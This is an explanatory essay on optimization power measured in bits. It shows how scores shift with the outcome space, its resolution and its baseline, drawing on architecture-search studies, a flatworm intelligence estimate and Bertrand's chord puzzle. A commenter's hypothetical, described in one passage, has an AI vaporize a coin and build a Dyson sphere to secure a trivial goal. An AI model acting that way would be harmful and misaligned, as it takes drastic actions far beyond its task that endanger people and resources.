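# How the Choice of Outcome Space Changes Measures of Optimization

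## Measuring optimization by counting outcomes

Optimization power measures, in bits, how strongly a process steers events toward outcomes that rank high on some ordering. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that happened. If half of the possible outcomes rank at least that high, the score is 1 bit, and if only one in a million does, it is about 20 bits. The measure comes from writing on the theory of AI, but the process can also be a person or natural selection.

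The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out this way of measuring optimization in two essays, *Optimization* (2008) and, six weeks later, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His first example was a Toyota Corolla. The car consists of roughly 10^29 atoms, and nearly every other arrangement of them would be undrivable. Most of the arrangements that do run would suit a driver less well; shuffling the parts of the air conditioner alone gives thousands of worse cars. So the Corolla sits in a tiny region of a huge space, and its designers had to hit that region. This is true even though the Corolla isn't the best possible car, because the faster and safer cars in the region are also very rare.

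### The formula

The *outcome space* is the set of outcomes that the measure treats as possible. A *preference ordering* ranks them from worse to better but doesn't specify how much better one is than another. It has to cover every pair of outcomes, because otherwise we couldn't always tell whether the process had done better than a given outcome, but ties are allowed. The ordering doesn't have to be a preference that anyone actually holds. One running example in Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) is a probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater, where the ordering is "lower is better".

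The *success set* contains every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one the process achieved, including that outcome itself. If all outcomes are equally likely, then

$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{size of success set}}{\text{size of outcome space}}$$

The logarithm of a fraction is negative, and the minus sign makes the result positive.

Eight equally likely states with no ties make a convenient test case. Altair uses it, and so does *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a short review of proposed measures.

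| Outcome achieved | Size of success set | Share of outcome space | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second best | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Third best | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth best | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Fifth best | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| Sixth best | 6 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| Seventh best | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Each additional bit halves the share, so the steps between outcomes are uneven. Moving from second best to best adds a full bit, while moving from worst to second worst adds about a fifth of a bit. This unevenness comes entirely from the counting, so the table would be the same even if the agent cared enormously about avoiding the worst state and hardly at all about the difference between the top two. With N equally likely outcomes, the score runs from 0 for the worst to log2 N for a single best outcome.

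Ties between outcomes affect their scores. In Altair's example, the aim is to get as many heads as possible in three coin flips. The eight possible sequences fall into only four ranks, because the order of the heads doesn't matter. Three heads scores 3 bits. Two heads scores only 1 bit, because four of the eight sequences have at least two heads. No result scores 2 bits.

Bits of optimization can be understood through a search that draws outcomes at random until one is good enough. If the success set has probability p, the search takes 1/p draws on average. Reaching the best of eight states takes an average of eight draws, which corresponds to log2 8 = 3 bits, and twenty bits corresponds to about a million draws. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) uses this kind of search to measure the resources a decision requires. This measure is proportional to the logarithm of the expected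 number of draws.

Only the worst outcome scores zero. The middle of the ordering scores about 1 bit, and choosing at random among the eight states scores 1.09 bits on average. Altair was uneasy that random choice scores above zero, and suggested that the difference between two scores is the useful quantity in practice. A system that moves from the fourth-best state to the best gains 2 bits, and one that stays in the same state gains nothing.

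### When outcomes are not equally likely

Counting works only if every outcome should have the same weight. Otherwise, probabilities replace the counts. The *baseline distribution* gives the probability of each outcome without the optimizer, and optimization power becomes minus the base-two logarithm of the success set's total probability under that distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* recommends this version even for finite spaces because the result is easy to interpret. For example, 2 bits means that the chance of doing at least this well without the optimizer was 1/4.

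Suppose the best of the eight states occurs half the time without the agent, and the other seven share the remaining half equally. An agent that brings about the best state now scores 1 bit instead of 3, and one that brings about the second-best state scores 0.81 bits instead of 2, although neither agent has done anything differently.

Probabilities also work for spaces with infinitely many outcomes, where counting fails. Suppose the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers better and intervals of equal length equally likely. A result of 0.99 has a success set of length 0.01, so it scores about 6.6 bits. A result of exactly 1 would score infinitely many bits. Altair accepts this, arguing that such a result really would be infinitely surprising.

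So far the score applies to a single outcome, but an agent often chooses an action without knowing exactly what will follow. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore averages the scores of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an action has an even chance of producing the best or the fourth best of eight equally likely states. These outcomes score 3 bits and 1 bit, so the action's expected score is 2 bits.

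### Adding up separate achievements

Bits add across independent processes. Suppose an agent lands in the top quarter of outcomes in one process (2 bits) and the top eighth in another, independent process (3 bits). The probability of doing both by chance is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is 5 bits. Additivity is one of the main attractions of using a logarithm, since it lets someone score two unrelated achievements separately and then add the scores.

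The separate scores of two independent processes add up to the joint score when the joint success set consists of the pairs that are at least as good in both processes. If the agent ranks pairs by their total instead, the joint score can differ from the sum. Suppose each process has eight equally likely states worth 0 to 7 points, and the agent reaches 6 in the first and 7 in the second. The separate scores are 2 bits and 3 bits, which add up to 5. But three of the 64 pairs have a total of 13 or more (6 and 7, 7 and 6, 7 and 7), so the joint score is log2(64/3), or about 4.4 bits. The processes are still independent, but the joint score is lower because the agent ranks 7 and 6 as highly as the pair it reached.

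Adding bits across attempts also raises a system's total when it merely repeats a task. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a mechanical solver for a puzzle with eight states. If the solver always reaches the single best state, it scores 3 bits on the first puzzle and has a total of 6 after the second, although it is no better at solving puzzles. Its average per attempt would stay at 3. It therefore seems sensible to distinguish a system's accumulated total from its expected score on one attempt.

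### Why Yudkowsky wanted the number

Yudkowsky's October essay treats the bits as a measure of surprise, meaning how improbable an outcome this good would be without an optimizer. Ten bits corresponds to a chance of 1 in 1,024. By ordinary Bayesian updating, he takes highly optimized outcomes to be strong evidence of an optimizer.

One reader objected that this resembles the reasoning behind p-values, where a statistician computes the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Suppose we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. Then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, because Bayesian updating compares the probability of the outcome with an optimizer to its probability without one, and the bit count gives only the second.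 If an optimizer would reach the success set nine times in ten, a figure that has to come from another source, then a 10-bit success favors the optimizer by a factor of about 920.

The measure also requires a way to decide which preference ordering to use. Yudkowsky gave the example of 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking string. Someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that string, and under an ordering that ranks it above all others, the string scores 30 bits. To test such claims, he borrows from the principle of minimum message length, which prefers the account of the data that makes the account and the data together as short as possible. Describing the supposed goal takes about 30 bits, the same as listing the flips, so assuming a goal doesn't shorten the message. Assuming a goal shortens it a lot for Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, because "it wins" is a very short description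 that predicts the end of the game far better than most people could predict the moves.

In a follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky also wanted to compare minds that have different goals. Average utility doesn't work for this, because the scale of a utility function, which assigns a number to how much an agent values each outcome, is arbitrary. Adding 3 to every utility, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so comparing one agent's 80 with another's 40 is meaningless. Rarity doesn't have this problem. If one agent wants a high number from a list of eight, another wants a low number, and each gets its second choice, both score 2 bits.

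Yudkowsky told a commenter that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits of optimization in some arbitrary domain. He described intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also takes into account the range of problems a mind can handle and its efficiency (he loosely suggested dividing by the resources used). Another commenter pointed out that a village idiot who was told the password to an enormous abandoned bank account could steer the world better than Einstein, though nobody would call him smarter.

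### What the formula leaves open

Hazen, Griffin, Carothers and Szostak published the same formula a year before Yudkowsky, as a measure of biological function, in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007). Their "functional information" counts configurations of a system, such as RNA sequences, instead of outcomes, and ranks them by how well they perform a task instead of by preference.

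The terminology is not settled. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a glossary page from a group that studies the theory of agents, reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, just as physicists define power as energy per unit of time. Yudkowsky's measure does not depend on time, so a process that takes a century to achieve 5 bits scores the same as one that takes a second.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the user must supply "a measure of the space of outcomes" as well as a preference ordering. He conceded that nobody will be able to calculate the exact figure for most real problems, but he thought it valuable as an ideal for more practical methods to approximate. A commenter on the follow-up asked him how to choose this measure, since real-world solutions don't come in separate, countable units.

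Measuring how optimized a Corolla is requires four choices. The first is which outcomes belong in the space, such as every arrangement of the atoms or only the arrangements that run. The second is the *resolution*, which is how finely the space divides into separate outcomes. It determines whether a Corolla with one screw a quarter-turn looser counts as a different car. The third is the *encoding*, the way of writing outcomes down as strings, numbers or programs. A list of atom positions and a set of blueprints can both describe the car, but a random list of positions is very different from a random blueprint. The fourth is the baseline distribution, which depends on what would have come off the production line without the work of Toyota's designers.

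## Adding or removing possible outcomes

The Corolla's designers get a higher score in bits if the possible outcomes include every arrangement of the car's atoms than if they include only the arrangements that run. Tim Tyler, a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, thought this made the measure nearly useless. He wrote that the score seemed to reflect mainly the size of the problem space, and asked why anyone would call it a "power" rather than a "factor".

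### Tyler's objection

The objection is that the score depends on how many outcomes the space contains, and that this number can change while the problem stays the same. If both claims are true, one solver can get different scores for the same work, so the score doesn't track ability.

The formula divides by the size of the space, so nobody disputes that the score depends on it. Tyler used examples to show that the size can change while the problem doesn't. One asks for the smallest prime number above a million, with a ceiling of either a billion or a trillion. The answer is 1,000,003 in both cases. A solver that counts upward from a million reaches it on the third try and never gets near the ceiling. Yet raising the ceiling adds about 10 bits:

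| Possible outcomes | Ceiling of a billion | Ceiling of a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| All whole numbers in the range | 29.9 bits | 39.9 bits |
| Only the primes in the range | 25.6 bits | 35.1 bits |

The rows differ because only about 51 million of the numbers between a million and a billion are prime. The question doesn't specify which row to use, so the same correct answer has four possible scores.

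The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrated Tyler's point with an even simpler example. An agent has to print a whole number, zero or higher, and wants it to be as small as possible, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are 10^10 possible outputs and the agent scores 33.2 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores 66.4 bits for the same obvious choice.

Tyler also imagined searching for the shortest program that outputs the human genome. He doubted that it matters whether the search covers programs smaller than 1 gigabyte or smaller than 10. The genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, so a program that simply lists them is smaller than 1 gigabyte, and any program above 1 gigabyte is a worse solution than that. But there are about 2^(8 billion) programs below 1 gigabyte and 2^(80 billion) below 10. If all programs count equally, raising the limit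 from 1 gigabyte to 10 adds 72 billion bits to the score of every solution smaller than 1 gigabyte.

Adding possible outcomes does make the problem harder for some solvers. Someone who guesses whole numbers at random needs a thousand times as many guesses to find 1,000,003 when the ceiling is a trillion rather than a billion. Yudkowsky made a similar point about a related complaint in the same thread, using the example of a searcher who tries random solutions and learns only whether each one works. The score is therefore accurate for random guessing, but hardly any solver worth measuring guesses at random, and the extra numbers make no difference to one that counts upward. That is enough to support Tyler's conclusion, at least when the scores come from different spaces. He preferred to count trials or time.

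### What an added outcome does to the score

In all of these examples the added outcomes are worse than the one achieved. Better outcomes have the opposite effect. Suppose that k of the n outcomes are in the success set, so that the score is log2(n/k). Now add m outcomes, of which j are at least as good as the one achieved. The new score is

$$\log_2 \frac{n+m}{k+j}$$

The score rises if (n+m)/(k+j) is greater than n/k. Multiplying out and cancelling gives km > nj, or j/m < k/n. The score therefore rises if good outcomes make up a smaller share of the additions than of the original space, falls if they make up a larger share, and stays the same if the shares are equal.

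For example, an agent that reaches the second best of eight states scores 2 bits. Adding eight more states can move its score in either direction:

| Added states at least as good | Success set | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 2 of 16 | 3 |
| 1 of 8 | 3 of 16 | 2.42 |
| 2 of 8 | 4 of 16 | 2 |
| 4 of 8 | 6 of 16 | 1.42 |
| 8 of 8 | 10 of 16 | 0.68 |

When a result is rare, adding a better outcome changes its score far more than adding a worse one. The best of a billion outcomes scores 29.9 bits. Adding another billion worse outcomes raises that score by one bit, but adding a single better outcome lowers it by one bit, and adding seven lowers it by three. Miscounting the outcomes at the bottom of the ordering therefore causes only a small error, unless the miscount is at least as large as the space itself. Overlooking a handful of outcomes at the top causes a much larger error.

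Removing outcomes reverses these effects. It also gives a useful way to split a score. If the smaller space still contains the whole success set, then

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{large space}}{\text{success set}} = \log_2 \frac{\text{large space}}{\text{small space}} + \log_2 \frac{\text{small space}}{\text{success set}}$$

With a ceiling of a billion, the 29.9 bits for finding 1,000,003 consist of 4.3 bits for landing on a prime and 25.6 bits for landing on the smallest one. Likewise, part of the Corolla's score is for being a car that runs, and the rest is for being a good one. Restricting the space to primes, or to cars that run, leaves out the bits for getting into that smaller space. This is reasonable if somebody else did that part of the work, but otherwise it undercounts what the optimizer did.

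### Spaces with no upper limit

Tyler complained that many search spaces have no boundary. For example, if the task is to find the shortest program that does some job, the space is the infinite set of all possible programs.

If Armstrong's printer has N possible outputs, an agent that wants small numbers and prints 0 scores log2 N bits, which grows without bound as N increases. The score of an agent with the same goal that prints a million also grows without bound, because its success set is still finite. With no limit on the printer, both agents score infinitely many bits, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them. Every working program in Tyler's example, however bloated, also scores infinitely many bits.

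Now suppose the agent wants large numbers. If it prints a million, its success set contains every number from a million up. As the limit rises, this set's share of the space approaches 1 and the score approaches zero. The same is true of any other number, so the agent scores zero bits whatever it prints, even though it strictly prefers larger numbers.

The trouble is that counting gives every outcome equal weight, and infinitely many whole numbers can't all have equal probability. If each number had some probability p above zero, any collection of more than 1/p numbers would have a total probability above 1. If each had probability zero, the total would be zero. (An interval such as 0 to 1 also contains infinitely many points, but there the probabilities attach to lengths, and the total length is finite.)

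If we calculate shares among the first n numbers and let n grow, the result depends on the order in which we list the numbers. In the usual order, half of them are even, so an agent that wants any even number scores 1 bit. If we list two odd numbers after each even one (0, 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11 and so on), every number still appears exactly once, but a third of the list is even and the agent scores 1.58 bits.

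Unequal probabilities do give finite scores. Suppose 0 has probability 1/2, 1 has probability 1/4, and each later number has half the probability of the one before. Then an agent that wants small numbers scores 1 bit for printing 0, and one that wants large numbers scores a million bits for printing a million. These scores come almost entirely from the chosen probabilities, so they are justified only to the extent that the baseline distribution is.

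### Comparing solvers within one space

Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed that a score should always be relative to a given space or class of spaces, and that scores from different spaces can't be meaningfully compared. Tyler accepted this, replying that an arbitrary ceiling doesn't matter if two solvers both face it.

How much of a comparison still holds after we add outcomes depends on where the new outcomes rank. Suppose solver A reaches the best of eight states and solver B reaches the fourth best, so A's success set contains one state and B's contains four. We then add eight states to the space they share.

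| Shared space | A | B | Gap | A's score divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original eight states | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 |
| Eight added below both | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 |
| Eight added between them | 4 bits | 0.4 bits | 3.6 bits | 9.6 |
| Eight added above both | 0.8 bits | 0.4 bits | 0.4 bits | 2 |

Adding only worse states does not change the gap between A's and B's scores. The gap is log2 of the size of B's success set divided by the size of A's, so the size of the space cancels out. This answers Tyler's examples, in which the extra numbers and programs all rank at the bottom. The ratio of the scores does change, however, so calling A "three times as powerful" as B is meaningless even within one space.

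The gap between the two solvers can change when the added states rank between their results or above them. The same two performances can then be 0.4 bits apart or 3.6. But A can never score lower than B, because every outcome at least as good as A's is also at least as good as B's.

Even the order of the solvers' scores is safe only if both solvers have the same preferences. In Yudkowsky's comparison of minds with different goals, one agent wanted a high number and the other a low one, and they tied at 2 bits. If their list is the numbers 1 to 8, they end up with 7 and 2. If the list is then extended to 16, the agent that wants low numbers rises to 3 bits, because only 1 and 2 are as good as what it got. The agent that wants high numbers falls to 0.68 bits, because ten of the sixteen numbers are at least 7. The tie is gone, even though both agents got the same numbers as before and still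 share an outcome space. A shared space is therefore a weaker safeguard when comparing solvers with different goals than when comparing solvers with the same goal.

### Search spaces that experts have already cleaned up

Researchers in neural architecture search ran into these problems. A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and operations. A search method automatically picks one from a "search space" of candidates that people have defined in advance. Different methods often used different search spaces, and their inventors compared the methods by the accuracy of the final networks. A method could therefore do well because it searched well or because its space contained hardly any bad networks.

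*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends two baselines to distinguish these explanations. *Random sampling* draws one architecture and returns it, so its expected performance is the average over the space. *Random search* draws many, evaluates them and keeps the best.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight neural architecture search methods with random sampling on five image datasets. For each method, they trained eight architectures it had chosen and eight drawn at random from its search space, using the same training procedure for both. The method's score was its average accuracy minus the random average, as a percentage of the random average. The 40 scores ranged from −3.44% to 2.87%, and 13 were negative. Only one method beat the random average on all five datasets.

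Random architectures were hard for search methods to beat because nearly all of them were good. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from the space belonging to DARTS, a widely used method, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The worst reached an accuracy of 96.18% and the best 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03%. Being the best of 214 amounts to 7.7 bits, but the best architecture was only about half a percentage point more accurate than the mean. The people who designed the space had already done most of the optimization by leaving out the bad networks. Switching from the plainest training procedure to the most elaborate one also raised accuracy by more than three points, far more than any search method gained over random sampling.

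The proposed score, improvement over the average of the space, removes the advantage a method gets from a well-designed space, as intended. However, it still depends on which candidates are in the space, and adding poor ones inflates it, much as it inflates a count in bits. For example, a network with 97.56% accuracy scores 0.55% against the DARTS average. If half of the candidates had averaged only 90%, the average of the space would have dropped to about 93.5%, and the same network would have scored 4.3%.

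*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) avoided the problem by searching the same spaces as DARTS. Earlier papers had reported large gains over random search, but some of their random searches had tried only 1, 8 or 24 architectures. With a budget similar to DARTS's, and by abandoning weak candidates early in training, Li and Talwalkar tried more than 300 architectures on a language task and more than 700 on CIFAR-10. On the language task, where lower scores are better, their random search closed most of the gap with DARTS, scoring 56.4, compared with 59.4 for the earlier random search and 55.7 for DARTS. On CIFAR-10, its average error was 3.03%, compared with 3.29% for the earlier random search and 2.76% for DARTS.

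*Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the rule of thumb that a random search with k draws can expect to find an architecture in the top 100/k percent of its space. Eight draws therefore give about 3 bits of optimization power, and 300 draws give about 8. Li and Talwalkar suggested rating a method by how many times more computation random search would need to match it. This rating is closely related to optimization power and has the same weakness. If a space is full of bad candidates, random search needs more draws, which raises the method's rating.

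According to the survey, random search does well in highly engineered spaces and poorly in large, diverse ones. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, for example, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, design a network for each task and then build a small search space around it, with several alternatives for each part. They compared random search in these spaces with random search in einspace, a far more varied space generated by a grammar of basic operations.

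| Task | Error after 160 draws, model-built space | Error after 1,000 draws, einspace |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.46% | 12.99% |
| CIFARTile | 11.28% | 69.10% |
| Chesseract | 33.51% | 38.54% |

By the survey's rule, 1,000 draws should score about 10 bits and 160 draws about 7.3, so the search with the higher score found the worse network on every task. This illustrates Tyler's objection with real data, although the space doesn't account for the whole difference, since the language model also chose how to train its networks. In a related test on CIFARTile, Jeong and colleagues retrained the network from their full pipeline with einspace's procedure. Its error rose from 8.48% to 17.99%, still less than half the 37.24% from einspace's own best search.

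The earlier split explains the low score. Random search accounted for only the 7.3 bits that remained after the language model had narrowed the options, which took the model up to 160 trials. A more sophisticated algorithm added little at that stage. In the spaces the model built, evolutionary search and random search each did better on three of six tasks.

Enlarging a space can also help, if the additions include better outcomes. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, studied systems in which a language model writes and revises programs to improve known mathematical bounds. On one problem, where lower is better, an elaborate evolutionary system and two simple sampling methods all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the programs searched a larger class of functions, which were also easier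 to optimize over. All three methods reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget.

Under the counting rule, the old answer of 0.3521 loses bits when the space expands, because the larger space contains better answers. That seems right if the score is meant to measure how close an answer comes to the best available. The loss is harder to defend as a judgment of the system that found 0.3521, since that system never had access to the larger space.

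### Scoring amoebas and flatworms

Architecture search at least has an explicit list of candidates. In biology, the person doing the scoring has to invent one. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose to measure the intelligence of living things, including those without brains, by their search efficiency:

$$K = \log_{10} \frac{\text{expected cost of a blind search}}{\text{expected cost of the organism's search}}$$

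Each unit of K is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 bits. Unlike optimization power, K accounts for the resources the organism actually used. But the resources a blind search needs depend on how many possibilities it must search.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's main example is a flatworm, *Dugesia japonica*. Its head degenerates in water containing barium chloride, but within 37 days it grows a new head that tolerates the chemical. About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known coding sequences differ in activity between the old head and the new one. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires changing a particular set of ten of these 2,700 genes, which gives 5.6 × 10^27 possible combinations. They also assume that 100,000 stem cells each try one combination every 30 hours, so a blind search would take about 6 × 10^27 seconds. That is about 2 × 10^21 times as long as 37 days, and K, the base-10 logarithm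 of this ratio, is about 21.

Nobody has measured how many genes have to change, and almost everything depends on that number. The same calculation with other assumptions gives:

| Genes that must change | Chosen from | Combinations | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 | 2,700 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 2,700 | 3.6 million | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2,700 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2,700 | 5.6 × 10^27 | 21 |
| 10 | 138,026 | 6.9 × 10^44 | 38 |

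The worm and its 37 days are the same in every row. If two genes are enough, the worm does about as well as chance. If one gene is enough, the worm is slower than a blind search, because the stem cells could try every option in a single 30-hour round.

Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate conservative and treat 21 as a minimum. It is conservative about which genes to choose from, since using all 138,026 sequences would add 17 units, but not about how many genes must change or how many combinations would work. They assume that only one combination works. If a million would produce a tolerant head, K drops from 21 to 15.

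They also argue that K automatically adjusts for the difficulty of the task, because the blind search and the organism's search both take longer in a larger space. In the flatworm example, only the blind search takes longer, because the organism's 37 days come from an experiment and don't depend on how many combinations someone decides to count.

The paper concedes much of this near its end. Switching between connection strengths, firing rates and spike sequences to describe a small brain circuit would change the size of the space by orders of magnitude, and so shift K by an additive constant. The paper counts it as a virtue that using K requires researchers to state such choices openly. That is a fair defense of publishing the calculation, but it doesn't make scores from different spaces comparable. The paper compares two systems by subtracting one K from the other, and the constants cancel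 only if both systems search the same space.

The amoeba in the other example is scored over a different space from the worm's. It crawls a tenth of a millimeter toward food in about 100 seconds, which would take roughly 17,500 seconds of random wandering, so its K is a little over 2. This figure also depends on the size of the space. The time for random wandering grows with the square of the distance, while the time for crawling straight at a steady speed grows in proportion to it, so a trip ten times as long would add one unit. The worm's published score is about 19 units higher than the amoeba's, but it would drop by 21 units, to below the amoeba's, if we assumed that two genes had to change instead of ten.

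## Dividing outcomes more finely or more coarsely

A score in bits can change even when nobody adds or removes a possibility. Suppose someone wants a die to land on six, and it does. If the outcomes are "six" and "not six", success is one outcome of two and the score is 1 bit. If the outcomes are the six faces, the score is 2.58 bits. Both lists cover every way the die can land, but the second splits "not six" into five outcomes.

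### When splitting changes the score

If s outcomes are in the success set and f are outside it, the score is log2(1 + f/s), so it depends only on the ratio of failures to successes. Splitting every outcome into the same number of parts doesn't change that ratio. If one of a Corolla's screws can sit in a thousand positions without affecting the drive, counting each position separately multiplies the numbers of good and bad cars by a thousand, so the score stays the same. The score rises only if the failures split into more parts than the successes, as with the die, and falls if the successes split into more parts than the failures. For example, if "six" splits into four outcomes according to which way the die is facing, while "not six" stays whole, rolling a six scores 0.32 bits.

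Probabilities remove this problem. A fair die has a 5/6 chance of "not six" however many pieces that outcome comes in, so a six scores 2.58 bits on either list. A coarse list can still lower the score by lumping the achieved outcome together with worse ones. If neighbors in a ranking of eight equally likely states form pairs, the best state ties with the second best, and reaching it scores 2 bits instead of 3. Merging neighbors can't raise the score, because the new success set contains everything in the old one. (KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, also never rises when outcomes merge.)

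A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave an example in which the goal itself divides outcomes coarsely. An AI's only goal is that a certain coin not show heads on its next flip. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that collects a star's energy) to power an endless check that the coin is gone. The AI scores slightly less than 1 bit, the same as someone who pocketed the coin. The score is below 1 bit because coins occasionally land on their edge, so an ordinary flip fails to show heads slightly more than half the time.

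The low score is correct because luck would have satisfied this goal about half the time. But a careful agent scores hardly more than a careless one. An agent that makes "not heads" 99% likely has an expected score of about 0.99 bits, so further precautions can add only about a hundredth of a bit. Yudkowsky's essay allows a separate score for devices, based on how well they serve a goal, so a Corolla can count as optimized even though few people value it for its own sake. By that standard, a working Dyson sphere would score an enormous number of bits, but those bits would measure how rare such a device is among arrangements of matter, not how rare it is for a coin not to land heads.

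### Grids over continuous spaces

When outcomes vary continuously, someone has to choose how finely to divide them before counting. Suppose the outcome is a point in a square with sides of length 1. If the success set is the left half, it contains 50 of the 100 cells in a grid with a spacing of 0.1 and 5,000 of the 10,000 cells in a grid with a spacing of 0.01, so it scores 1 bit on both. If the success set is only the single best cell, it scores 6.6 bits on the first grid and 13.3 on the second, and each further tenfold reduction in spacing adds 6.6 bits.

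The entropy of a rounded number behaves similarly. Entropy is the average number of bits it takes to specify a variable's value. If we round a continuous variable X to cells of width Δ, then for small cells

$$H(X_\Delta) \approx h(X) + \log_2 \frac{1}{\Delta}$$

Here h(X), the *differential entropy*, depends on the variable's distribution but not on the grid, while the second term grows without limit as the cells shrink. A number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 has a differential entropy of 0 bits, and one distributed uniformly over the lowest eighth of that range has −3 bits. With cells 1/1024 wide, their entropies are 10 and 7 bits. Halving the cell width raises these to 11 and 8 bits, so the gap is still 3 bits.

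The score of a fixed region is likewise a difference, the logarithm of the number of cells in the whole space minus the logarithm of the number in the region. Refining the grid adds the same amount to both terms, so the score stays the same. For a single best cell, the second term is log2 1 = 0 on every grid, so the score grows as the grid is refined.

Real performances usually lie between these cases. Suppose two players throw darts at a point in the square and want to land as close to it as possible. One misses by 0.04 and the other by 0.004. On grids that have a cell centered on the target, they score roughly as follows:

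| Grid spacing | Misses by 0.04 | Misses by 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.01 | 7.7 bits | 13.3 bits |
| 0.001 | 7.6 bits | 14.3 bits |
| No grid (areas) | 7.6 bits | 14.3 bits |

On the coarsest grid, both darts land in the same cell as the target, so the players tie. Once the cells are much smaller than the distance by which a player misses, refining them further makes hardly any difference. It is therefore sensible to use a grid with cells smaller than the error of every solver in the comparison. This rule doesn't work for a solver that hits the target exactly, as a mathematician might by solving an equation.

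Resolution can also change how hard a problem is. In *When to be Discrete*, Thomaser, de Nobel and colleagues (2024) rounded the inputs of standard test problems to various precisions and ran several search algorithms on them. One problem was to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of ten variables, each between −5 and 5. Measured by counting cells, reaching the best cell is worth about 66 bits at a spacing of 0.1 and 133 bits at 0.001. A simple genetic algorithm with 50,000 evaluations solved the coarse version in every run and the fine version in none. An evolutionary algorithm for whole-number problems solved both versions in every run with 5,000 evaluations.

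The difference arises because the genetic algorithm changes a variable by drawing a new value at random from the whole range, while the other algorithm favors small steps and adapts their size. With a hundred times as many values, the genetic algorithm is a hundred times less likely to draw the right one, so the extra 66 bits correspond to extra difficulty for it but not for the other algorithm. A coarse grid can also cause trouble. For example, CMA-ES, a leading method for continuous problems, can get stuck when its steps shrink below the width of a cell, because all the points it then tries have the same value.

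### Cubes, chords and the principle of indifference

Even an extremely fine grid leaves open which quantity to divide evenly. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, which Schwarz discusses in *Simplicity and indifference*, makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 cm, and so with volumes between 0 and 8 cubic centimeters. A side of 1 cm is halfway up the range of sides, but its volume is only an eighth of the way up the range of volumes. Suppose an agent produces a cube with a side of exactly 1 cm. Its score depends on what it wanted and on what we measure:

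| Quantity divided evenly | Agent wants small cubes | Agent wants large cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Face area | 2 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Volume | 3 bits | 0.19 bits |

The rows describe the same cubes in the same order of preference. Dividing the tenth power of the side length into equal intervals would give the first agent 10 bits, so we can give it any score if we are free to choose the coordinate.

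Equal weights usually rest on the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to alternatives when there is no reason to favor any of them. In Schwarz's formulation, the alternatives have to be similar in a certain respect, and it is hard to explain which respect counts. The axioms of probability don't determine which one, because length, area and volume all satisfy them when scaled to add up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out. Knowing how the factory works would settle the question. If its machines choose the side so that every length is equally likely, the chance of a side of at most 1 cm is 1/2 whether the customer measures sides or volumes.

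The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a similar puzzle in 1889: what is the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? Picking the chord's two endpoints at random gives 1/3, picking its distance from the center at random gives 1/2, and picking its midpoint at random from the whole disk gives 1/4. An agent that wants long chords and draws one exactly as long as the triangle's side therefore scores 1.58, 1 or 2 bits, respectively.

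The physicist E. T. Jaynes replied in 1973 that the puzzle has one right answer. The puzzle doesn't specify the circle's size, position or orientation, so the answer shouldn't depend on any of them. Only one distribution of chords meets all three requirements, and it gives a probability of 1/2. Jaynes also tossed straws onto a circle on the floor, and the 128 that crossed it fit this distribution well.

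For continuous entropy, Jaynes proposed a *reference density* m(x), which specifies how densely the points of an ever finer grid lie in each region:

$$H = -\int p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\, dx$$

Switching from side lengths to volumes changes p and m by the same factor, so the result stays the same. A baseline distribution likewise keeps optimization power unchanged under such a switch. But someone still has to specify m, which Jaynes derives from invariance.

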